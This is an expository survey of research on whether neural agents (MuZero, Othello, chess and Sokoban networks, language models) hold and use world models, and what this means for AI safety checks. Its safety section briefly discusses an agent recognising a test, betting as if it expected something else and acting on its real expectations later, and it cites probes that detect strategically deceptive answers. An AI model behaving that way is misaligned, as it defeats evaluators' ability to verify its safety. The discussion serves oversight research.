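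### What MuZero learned about its games

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, plays Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and 57 Atari video games by searching ahead. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched using rules supplied by its programmers, whereas MuZero learns the model it searches with. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe its three connected networks in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third predicts, from any hidden state, how the game will turn out and which moves are promising. To choose a move, MuZero applies these networks along many imagined continuations and favours the move that its search explored most.

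Training compares the model's predictions over five steps with recorded games and adjusts all three networks to improve the predicted rewards, values and moves. It does not require a hidden state to match a position on the board. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as an abstract, value-equivalent model.

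MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also matched AlphaZero at Go when both had ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as MuZero's searches in training. In Atari games, longer searches helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move.

Playing well doesn't guarantee that an agent's model is value equivalent for every policy. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that MuZero's training limits the model's value error only for the policy it is currently playing. Their proof that planning finds the best policy requires the model to give the correct value for every deterministic policy.

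In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained dozens of MuZero agents on pole-balancing, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. The predictions were nearly perfect for the first few steps but got worse towards the end of the five- or ten-step training horizon. They were also worse for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In pole-balancing and the moon landing, models from early in training gave badly wrong evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later.

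He and colleagues then let the agents search without the network's suggestions of promising moves. Planning with the learned model failed completely in the moon-landing task and Breakout. In pole-balancing it worked partly, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. This was a harsher test than normal play, because the researchers had also replaced MuZero's estimates of a position's value with random continuations inside the model. Still, the result fits the other measurements, because the suggested moves keep the search among actions like those in the training data, where the model is accurate.

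In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an extra network that turned each hidden state back into a picture of the game. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and blurred by the twentieth. In Breakout the ball was often missing, and in Ms. Pacman the ghosts were blurry. Because the extra network affected training, it encouraged the hidden states to contain the picture. The results therefore show what MuZero's hidden states can hold, not necessarily what they hold in an ordinary version. Playing strength changed little, which suggests that the extra detail was not essential.

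One decoded Gomoku search included impossible continuations, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after someone had won. The decoded images of these positions were blurred, but the model still predicted the winner accurately for about ten moves past the end of the game. In Go, errors in value partly cancelled out when the search averaged over many positions. Larger searches continued to improve play at Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

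MuZero uses its model, because its search runs on the model's predictions. The model mainly encodes who is likely to win, or how many points will follow, after moves like the ones MuZero tends to play. If the rules of Go changed, an engineer couldn't update the model by correcting an entry, as they could with the planner's table. If MuZero were given the goal of capturing as many stones as possible, nothing in it would predict captures. The recovery theorem doesn't apply because MuZero has only one goal in each game, so an observer can't use the theorem to compute the rules of Go from MuZero's moves.

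### Models with parts missing

A model can also be accurate about what it covers and leave out the rest. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes models that predict the results of only some actions in some states from models that predict only certain parts of the state. The shortcut that compares r with 0.7N − 0.5 contains a model of the first kind, because that model covers only pushing a shut door. A model of the second kind might predict whether the door will open but not whether the hall light will come on.

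Leaving actions out of a model is fairly safe if the agent knows which ones are missing, because it can plan with the others and avoid those. *What can I do here?* (2020) builds such partial models from affordances, the opportunities for action that a situation offers. The designer lists intents, or results worth bringing about, and the model covers only actions that achieve one of them. This reduces the work of planning, and in the paper's experiments the partial models generalized better than full ones. However, the designer has to choose the intents in advance, and the paper leaves the long-term side effects of actions that match no intent for later work. For example, if the only intent is an open door, the model will omit whether the door hits someone behind it.

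*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) extends the idea to actions that last several steps, such as "push until the door opens". A model that predicts only where this action ends will predict an open door with probability 1, whether each push has a 70% or a 0.1% chance of opening it. If the model also predicts how long the action takes, it will predict an average of 1.43 pushes in the 70% case, and dividing 1 by 1.43 recovers the 70%.

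Leaving out part of the state is riskier, because the missing part may affect what remains. Suppose the door opens on 90% of pushes on dry days and 30% on damp days, and two days in three are dry. A model that ignores the weather will settle on the correct average, 0.7. Given the two-push bet, a planner using this model calculates the chance of two successes as 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and bets on at least one failure. But both pushes happen on the same day, so the chance of two successes is 0.81 on a dry day and 0.09 on a damp one, which averages 0.57. The planner makes the wrong bet even though its model gives the correct probability for any single push, averaged over the weather.

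The recovery procedure can mislead when an agent has only a partial model, because it returns a number for every transition the observer asks about, whether or not the agent has a prediction for it. An agent that always picks the same side of a bet when it has no prediction would seem to expect the transition always or never to happen. The method of Lu and colleagues suits agents with partial models better because it certifies competence one transition at a time and recovers only the parts of the dynamics on which the agent has shown that it can bet well.

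### A model of what, and for which questions

Richens and colleagues measure a world model by ε, the largest error in any of its transition probabilities. The model that always predicts the middle room has ε = 1, the worst possible, although it leads to the right choice for the goal used to compute those values. A partial model has no ε until someone fills in the missing rows. A table of expected visits contains no transition probabilities, though someone can compute them from the table and the policy.

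Zhu allows for such cases by defining a model by its purpose. A model of the atmosphere for weather forecasting, for example, captures the properties that matter for the forecast. That is reasonable, but then the claim that an agent has a model is incomplete unless it specifies what is being modeled and which questions the model can be used to answer correctly. The agent at the 80% door has a model of how much time it will spend with the door open if it keeps its present habits. This model can be used to evaluate those habits under any new reward, but not to work out what to do if the hinge rusts.

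The fuller statement is also easier to test. The claim that MuZero has a model of Go could mean that it can predict which points will be occupied twenty moves from now, or only that it can predict who will be ahead. Guei and colleagues' blurred boards are evidence against the first claim but hardly bear on the second.

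## Information decoded from a neural network and information it uses

Guei and colleagues got their pictures of MuZero's imagined boards by training an extra network to decode its hidden states. Most researchers who look for a world model inside a neural network use a simpler decoder, called a probe. They record the network's internal activity on many inputs and train the probe to predict some quantity from it, such as the position of a box. If the probe predicts the quantity accurately on new inputs, the activity carries enough information to determine it.

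A probe may decode information that the network itself never worked out. Suppose a network watches twenty pushes at an unfamiliar door before betting on whether it will open, and its memory keeps a plain record of the twenty results. A complex enough probe could learn to count the successes and divide by twenty. Its estimates of how often the door opens would be accurate, but the probe would be doing the counting. Richens and colleagues similarly object that methods relying on labelled examples can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both. The network might also count the successes and store the result, but choose its bets without using it.

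### Controls and removals

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to read these labels from a language model's activity. The language model can't have learned labels made up afterwards, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. If the same probe reads real grammatical categories much better than random labels, its success probably comes more from the language model. Other researchers train the same probe on an untrained network, or directly on the raw input, and compare the scores.

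In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether language models use the information that probes can read from their activity. They trained linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activity, to read a grammatical property. They then deleted the directions in the activity that the probes relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could read the property. Finally, they measured how much worse the model predicted words. A probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

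Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, repeated this kind of test on a task whose correct method is known. They trained small transformers, which use attention weights to set how much information they draw from each earlier position in the input, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Probes could also read how deeply nested each position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting. Deleting the directions for depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and deleting a few directions for distance had almost none. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random attention link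 lowered accuracy by about one point.

A network may use a direction even if deleting it leaves the network's predictions unchanged, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Further tests by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the depth and distance directions help set the attention weights, so the network may use them even though deleting them did not change its predictions.

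### Editing the activity

A successful deletion shows that some information matters to the network, but not that the network uses it as information about the world. To test that, researchers edit the activity, which is the same test as overwriting the planner's 0.7. They change the activity until the probe gives a different reading, let the rest of the network run, and compare the result with what would be right if the world matched the new reading.

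*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found a pattern in the activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, that tracked how uncertain the model was about its next word. When the researchers pushed this pattern across a range of 0.93 nats, a unit of uncertainty, the model's actual uncertainty moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in ordinary text. Pushing a different pattern, which tracked how surprising a word was, moved the model's uncertainty by roughly the full size of the push. The editing method therefore works on this model, but the model's internal estimate of its own uncertainty has little effect on what it writes.

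An edit should also leave unrelated information unchanged. For models of dynamics, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds a stricter requirement. After a single edit, the model must predict everything that would follow from the edited state, and the result must differ from that of a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target.

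### A board inside an Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did an influential early experiment of this kind with the board game Othello, in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The researchers trained a transformer to predict legal next moves, using 20 million games of random legal moves written only as lists of squares. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. When they removed from training every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network could not simply have memorised games.

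Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of the board's squares at the best layer of the network, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, but a follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that they are enough if each disc is labeled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Whether the network seemed to encode the board in a simple form therefore depended on whether the researchers chose labels that matched how its activity distinguishes the discs.

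Li and colleagues then edited the activity so that the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They did this for 1,000 boards that can arise in a game and 1,000 that can't. Without the edit, the predictions differed from the edited board's legal moves by an average of 2.68 moves on the possible boards and 2.59 on the impossible ones. With the edit, they differed by 0.12 and 0.06. The impossible boards are the stronger test, because the network can't have seen them in training. However, the researchers had to edit five layers in succession, because when they changed only one, the next layer sometimes restored the disc's original colour.

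This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board's current state, but not that it has a model of the dynamics. To keep track of the colours, the network must somehow apply the rule about trapped discs to past moves. But it only has to list the legal moves, so it never needs to predict what the board would look like after any of them.

### Does the network have one consistent board or map?

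Predicting legal moves is also a weak test of whether a network keeps track of the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns and a thousand rows, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

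"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes comparing whole continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a network that tracks the state should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the network should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other. The paper also tests transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, checking whether they still find valid routes when, at each step, there is some chance that a random legal turn replaces the one the network chose.

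| Routes used in training | Next turn legal | Location read by a probe | Same place treated alike | Valid routes, no detours | With 1% detours | With 10% | With 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes under randomly altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

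The first two networks do very well on the usual measures, and a probe can nearly always read the taxi's location from them. But they fail after a few unexpected turns. The network trained on random walks handles detours, although it often allows different continuations after routes that end at the same place. The map that the researchers drew from that network's directions had streets with impossible orientations that passed over other streets.

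These tests use only behaviour, so a network that passes them might still work like the table at the door. We learn more about the inside of a network when it fails, because an agent that took every answer from one accurate map would pass. The exact scores depend on the probability below which a turn counts as ruled out, which the researchers set at 1%.

The Othello network trained on random games did well on both comparisons and kept playing almost perfectly after detours, which supports Li and colleagues' result. A version trained on championship games failed, as did GPT-4 on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time.

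### Learning a new task from the same network

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what trained networks could learn from further training. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Then they trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and used software to find the formula that best fitted its outputs. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In three of the formulas, the force did not depend on distance.

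This network does predict dynamics, since it gives a planet's next position from its earlier ones, but that knowledge isn't in a form that transfers to questions about force. The test was also somewhat harsh. A light planet's path barely depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the orbits contained little information about a mass the network needed to predict the force. That doesn't explain why the formulas were also wrong about distance, which the network could calculate from the positions.

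The same researchers ran a similar test with Othello, comparing a transformer pretrained on the game with an untrained one. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained each transformer on a few labeled examples, and checked how often it gave the same answer for different games that led to the same board. The pretrained transformer did so 70% of the time, and the untrained one 71%. The pretrained transformer was also more likely than the untrained one to give the same answer for different boards, especially boards with the same legal moves.

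Li and colleagues' experiment measured only whether the predicted legal moves changed as they should. A network that kept just enough information about the board to list the legal moves could pass that test. As Vafa and colleagues point out, when a probe can read several descriptions of the state from a network, the probe's accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses.

### Chess networks that break the rules

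Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found a clearer separation between the board position that can be decoded from a network and the moves the network makes. They trained 24 networks to continue chess games written as lists of moves. The networks trained on the most games gave legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests. A program then played against each network, always choosing the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. It got an illegal move from most of the networks in nearly every game.

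They also used probes to decode the board from each network's final layer. In games where an opponent tried to mislead the probe, the networks trained on eight million games or more still made some illegal moves. Only 2% to 19% of those moves were legal on the board the probe decoded. So the decoded board usually showed that the move was illegal, but the network made it anyway.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of these networks. Their conclusion holds for boards decoded from the final layer, which is followed only by the output step. An earlier layer might have used a board to narrow down the candidate moves. Li and colleagues' successful edits started in the middle of their network, so testing only the final layer could miss this kind of use.

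### Look-ahead in chess

Networks that choose moves, rather than continue lists of them, might also represent what will happen next. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network from Leela Chess Zero that chooses moves without a search program. The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board. The researchers replaced the activity at one square with activity from a run on a different position and measured how much this weakened the network's preference for the best move. The effect was unusually large at squares where pieces would land later in the best line of play. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line.

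The probe result alone would be weak evidence of planning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information about the future can be present because it helps with the current prediction, and that strong evidence of planning needs effects on both the future target and the steps that prepare for it. The effects of replacing activity at future squares are better evidence because they show that the network's present move depends on activity tied to later moves.

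Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that players can hardly solve without looking ahead, so their result shows that the network can look ahead, not that it usually does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles whose solutions the network finds partway through its computation and then loses, which its subtitle attributes to learned preferences overriding the look-ahead. The Leela network that preferred a pawn capture to an immediate checkmate may be another example.

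These studies found a plan, meaning a sequence of likely moves. The plan must reflect the rules of chess, but the studies did not isolate a part of the network that gives the result of an arbitrary move.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by a model-free method over 250 million steps (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. Earlier research had found that agents of this design solve more puzzles if they get extra time to compute before acting.

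The researchers trained linear probes to read, for every square, the direction (if any) from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction (if any) in which a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the puzzle. The readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the readings predicted what it later did more accurately.

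To test whether the agent uses these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited the agent's activity so that the probes' output was "never" along the short route and pointed towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with about 30% with edits in random directions. It pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random directions.

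So the agent has a plan and uses it. The plan represents what this agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result. Like a table of expected visits, it combines the dynamics with the agent's own choices, and doesn't represent what would happen if the agent did something else.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found part of the dynamics in a similar agent by examining its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during play. The agent's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with a number for every square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means roughly that a box or the agent will move from there in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Edits to the channels that track the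 agent's own movement succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 21% for edits based on probes. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also relying on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

The weights that connect these channels extend a plan by one square at a time. If the plan has a box moving right from one square, they raise the number for moving right on the next square. Walls add negative numbers, which travel back along the route and erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights part of a learned transition model because they encode how each action changes a position. The agent had trained only on ten-by-ten grids, but when the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, it solved a forty-by-forty puzzle.

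That shows that the agent builds its plans with these weights. A stricter test would be to change the weights to describe a different game, such as one in which boxes slide two squares, and check whether the agent's plans became correct for that game.

### Must the model be in the activity?

Richens and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model in its activations, or internal activity, "as the policy is a function of those activations". This inference fails for a single run of the network, because the activations in one run only have to determine one action for one goal and one history. The weights determine the whole policy, which covers every goal and history.

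Suppose a network has learned to place perfect ten-try bets at the sticking door. Given r = 6, it pushes. A network trained at a door that opens on 80% of pushes would also push, so the two networks could have identical activity in that run. An observer needs answers from several runs to estimate the door's chance of opening. The information might be spread over weights used in different runs, so that no single run contains an estimate of the chance. If "activations" means the activity in all the runs for all the goals, the claim is true, but it adds nothing to the fact that the agent's answers determine the model.

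The inference is stronger when the agent has to learn about its environment before it knows its goal. Suppose a network observes twenty pushes at an unfamiliar door and then receives a bet. Its weights are the same whatever the door is like, so what it has learned about this door must be in its activations when the bet arrives, as in Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem.

The Sokoban agent's plan for each new puzzle layout is in its activity. Taufeeque and colleagues found the rules for moving boxes, which are the same in every puzzle, in its weights. A researcher who trained probes only on the activity could miss these rules. Weights can determine a model without encoding it, but Taufeeque and colleagues could read the direction of movement directly from the weights, without a recovery procedure.

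### Do interventions assume what they are meant to show?

Richens and colleagues also object to using interventions as evidence of a world model. Researchers edit an agent's internal state and conclude that the state is a world model if the agent adapts its behaviour as though the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that this in effect assumes that the agent behaves competently under such changes. By the 2024 theorem on agents that adapt, such an agent must already have a causal model, so they say that using its adaptation to show that it has a world model "risks circular reasoning".

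The theorem does closely relate the information decoded from an agent to the information it uses. Levine contrasts an adaptable agent with a thermostat, which holds a set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. An agent that kept succeeding after someone rewired those mechanisms would need to keep track of what each one does.

But researchers who edit a network don't have to assume that it will respond consistently. They can test whether it does, and sometimes it doesn't, as with Llama's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the agent does respond consistently, the theorem may help explain why this is strong evidence of a model, but being strong doesn't make the evidence circular. The variant of the recovery procedure that returns the agent's own model is more open to the charge of circularity, because it assumes that the agent's choices are consistent with some model.

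Editing an agent's model also differs from changing its environment. If someone overwrites the planner's 0.7 with 0.2, the real door still opens on 70% of pushes, and the planner starts to lose bets it used to win. Its choices would be good only if the altered model were correct. The theorem, by contrast, concerns agents that know how their environment has actually changed and do well in it.

The charge applies more strongly to how researchers choose the layer, strength and direction of their edits. If they try many combinations, keep the one that produces the expected behaviour, and blame every failure on a badly chosen edit, then no result could count against a world model. Comparing the chosen edits with random ones helps. In Bush and colleagues' experiment with boxes, edits to the first layer succeeded 56% of the time and random ones 32%. That difference is modest, and success varied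 widely between random directions. In the third layer, the figures were 81% and 4%.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a planned causal test of whether a signal that a probe can read while a language model is reasoning controls the model's final answer. The set-up failed a check that the researchers had specified in advance, so they recorded the result as uninterpretable. They then ran one exploratory test. Just before the model mentioned one candidate answer, they replaced its activity at one layer with activity from just before it had mentioned another. The model's next mention switched to the other candidate in 70% of 397 cases, but its final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing.

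## Which sense of having a model safety claims need

Work on AI safety often assumes that a capable agent has a world model. Researchers hope to use that model to check the agent's plans, find out what it can foresee, or correct it. These uses depend on different senses of having a model, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Safety claim | Sense of "model" it requires |
| --- | --- |
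| Someone can extract a model from any capable agent and check its plans with it | Recoverable |
| The agent can foresee a given harm | Used, with the harm among its predictions |
| The agent plans | Used, by comparing predicted results |
| Editing the agent's model will change its conduct | Used, and encoded where an editor can find it |
| Model-free training yields systems without a model | Unclear, since the answer differs from sense to sense |

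### Checking plans with an extracted model

Several proposals for AI safety involve testing an agent's plans on an accurate model of its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that capable agents may soon work in environments that nobody knows how to model. Their theorem suggests recovering the missing model from the agent itself.

A recoverable model is enough for this purpose. Someone checking a plan needs the right probabilities, whether or not the agent stores them, so a model recovered from the table is as useful as one recovered from the planner.

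The recovered probabilities are approximate, so a careful check has to allow for error. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) certifies a policy by evaluating it in every plausible world, not just the one supplied to the planner. Suppose an evacuation plan leaves time for five pushes at the sticking door. We can infer from a perfect agent's ten-try bets that each push works with a probability between about 0.645 and 0.741. Five pushes would then open the door with a probability between 99.4% and 99.9%, so a rule that requires 99% would approve the plan for every door consistent with the agent's bets.

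The number of questions an observer must ask rises quickly with the size of the environment. The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment has 20 states and 5 actions, so there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With hundred-try bets, each combination takes about seven questions, or 14,000 in total, which a computer could manage easily. But if ten yes-or-no facts describe the environment, such as whether each of ten doors is open, it has 1,024 states and more than a million possible transitions for each action. With thirty facts, it has about a billion states. An observer can ask fewer questions by grouping next states, but must still ask something about every combination of state and action, unless they assume that some states work alike.

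Someone also has to write the list of states, and the recovered model can't include anything the list omits. If the list records only whether a door is open, the check will approve a plan that hits a person standing behind the door. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem with world models that a language model writes from a description of a situation. Such a world model can run correctly and be consistent but leave out a relevant participant or action.

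Rare accidents are hard to detect even if they are on the list. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one that is competent only up to some depth, need not have learned very unlikely transitions. Even a perfect agent's bets can fail to reveal them. Suppose one push in a thousand sets off an alarm. If the observer offers bets on a hundred pushes, the agent will always bet on "at most r" alarms, even when r is 0, because a hundred pushes pass without an alarm about 90% of the time. The observer will therefore estimate the chance of an alarm as zero. To detect it, the observer needs bets on at least 693 pushes, where at least one alarm becomes more likely than none. For a one-in-a-million accident, the bets must cover about 693,000 tries.

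The procedure also assumes that the agent pursues the goals the observer sets and behaves as it normally would. An agent that recognised the test could bet as though the door hardly ever opened, and later act on its real expectations. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a system that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as one that never had it. Recovery relies on the same kind of record, so it is least reliable for the agents people have most reason to distrust.

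Training a separate model avoids this difficulty. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes language models trained to predict what an agent's proposed action will do on a website. The agent can proceed only if the predicted outcome is good. This made agents more successful at web tasks and prevented some catastrophic actions. The separate model has to learn about the environment from other data, which Richens and colleagues hoped to avoid, but it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

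### Two doctors with the same record

An extracted model describes the environment in which the observer questioned the agent. Predicting what the agent will do after conditions change is harder. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how well an observer can predict this from the agent's decisions and their results. They assume that the agent takes the action that is best according to a model guiding it, and that the model is accurate about what each action does in the original environment. They use "model" for whatever tracks the agent's decisions, and make no claim about the agent's architecture.

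In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients have either low or high blood pressure. They come in five equally common kinds, but nobody can tell which kind a patient is. The AI knows exactly how often each treatment leads to recovery at each level of blood pressure.

The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure high. Nobody has yet seen what happens when patients whose pressure is usually low have high pressure, so the data fit more than one answer. The table shows two models the AI might have. Each cell gives the result of treatment A, then of treatment B.

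| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | Recovers without the second drug? (A, B) | With it, on the first model (A, B) | With it, on the second model (A, B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High | No, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| 2 | Low | No, yes | No, no | Yes, no |
| 3 | Low | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
| 4 | High | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| 5 | Low | No, no | No, yes | Yes, no |
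| Share who recover | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

The two models agree about every patient who isn't taking the second drug. An AI with either model prescribes B at first, and no record of its prescriptions and their results can show which model it has. Once patients start taking the second drug, an AI with the first model keeps prescribing B, and an AI with the second switches to A.

Recovering the dynamics wouldn't help if the observer's bets involved only the two treatments, because both models give those the same probabilities. The observer would have to add the second drug to the AI's possible actions and offer bets about it.

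### When an observer can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose a given treatment. The second drug makes no difference to patients whose blood pressure is already high, so the observer can tell from the data what happens to them. The other patients might or might not recover. To rule out A, the observer assumes that all of these other patients would recover on A and none would on B. If B is still better, then it is better under every model that fits the data.

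Let h be the share of patients whose blood pressure is usually high, and let a and b be the shares of all patients who have high pressure and recover on A and on B. The observer can rule out A if and only if

b > a + (1 − h).

In the example, h is 0.4, a is 0.2 and b is 0.4. The right-hand side is 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. Swapping the treatments gives 0.2 > 0.4 + 0.6, which is also false, so the observer can't rule out B either. The AI might expect B's recovery rate to be anything from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher.

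If 70% of patients usually had high blood pressure, and the treatments worked as well for them as before, B would be certain to cure at least 70%. A could cure at most 35% + 30% = 65%, so the observer could rule out A. In general, an agent's record is a better guide to how it will perform in new conditions if those conditions were already common.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. The prediction also gets worse if the AI's goal differs slightly from the one its doctors intended. Suppose the AI's own standard of health is certain to agree with the doctors' standard for only 90% of the patients the doctors count as recovered. The range for B's advantage then widens to between −64 and 82 points.

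So even if an agent uses a model, its behaviour only partly determines which one. Looking inside the agent could settle the matter. If the AI turned out to be a list of prescriptions with no entry for the second drug, anyone who read the list would know it would keep prescribing B.

### Foreseeing a harm

Suppose someone is standing behind the door and pushing it might hit them. If the planner has a row giving the chance of a collision, and consults it before pushing, the planner foresees the harm. An engineer who knew about the danger might write a table that avoids pushing, but then the engineer, not the table, foresaw the harm. The recovery procedure could return the same chance of a collision for both agents.

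Failing to recover a prediction of harm from an agent's policy doesn't show that the agent lacks one. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might learn a good model but plan badly with it, in which case the model recovered from its choices would be less accurate than the one it learned. A probe might then find a prediction that their procedure missed.

Bellot and colleagues ask what an agent's behaviour reveals about the harm it expects to cause. They count treatment B as harming a patient who doesn't recover on B but would have recovered on treatment A. If A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%, an AI that knows only those rates could believe that B cures everyone A would cure and so harms nobody. It could also believe that A would cure exactly the 40% whom B doesn't cure, so that B harms all of them. The rates therefore only limit the AI's estimate of harm to between 0 and 40% of patients.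 Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour can never show whether an AI considers its decisions fair, under one definition of fairness that asks whether a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

Finding the prediction of harm inside the agent and editing it would give better evidence of foresight. If lowering the predicted chance of a collision made the agent push more readily, that prediction would be guiding its choice. The Othello and Sokoban experiments did this for boards and routes, not harms. Seth and Sankarapu cite a related result on deception, in which probes caught 95% to 99% of a language model's strategically deceptive answers while raising false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Such a probe could be very useful as an alarm, but a model could represent that its answer is deceptive without predicting what the deception will lead to.

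### Planning

An agent that plans might find a harmful course of action that nobody trained it to take, so it matters both whether an agent has a model and whether it plans. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates the model from the planner that uses it. The same model can serve many planners, and separating the two makes it easier to tell whether a failure came from wrong dynamics, a wrong objective or a poor search.

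An agent can use a world model without planning, as the agent with a dial for choosing among a hundred tables does. The evidence that agents plan comes from particular systems, such as MuZero and the Sokoban agent. The recovery theorem does not provide this evidence, because it also applies to the table, which does not plan.

Agents based on language models often write out predicted steps, and those predictions can be wrong. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to open a door, predicts that it has opened, and keeps planning as if it were open when it is still shut. This error suggests that the prediction guides the later steps, although an agent that assumed every action worked would make the same mistake. A planner with a false model may be more dangerous than one with an accurate model, and the theorem would not cover the planner with the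 false model because it would not be competent enough.

### Editing the model

An engineer can change an agent's behavior by correcting its model only if the engineer can find the model and the agent uses it. The planner's 0.7 meets both conditions, but each of the learner's estimates affects only one goal. Recovering 0.7 from either agent's policy wouldn't tell the engineer which part of the agent to edit.

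Current language-model agents are often more like the learner. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), they usually have pieces of a world model scattered across their prompts, the network's weights, stores of retrievable text, tools and the code that runs them. This makes the pieces hard to inspect and update. If an engineer corrects a fact in the prompt, the agent may still act on an old version in its weights. Edits have worked in some networks and failed in others, so engineers have to test whether an edit works for each agent and each fact.

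### Model-free training

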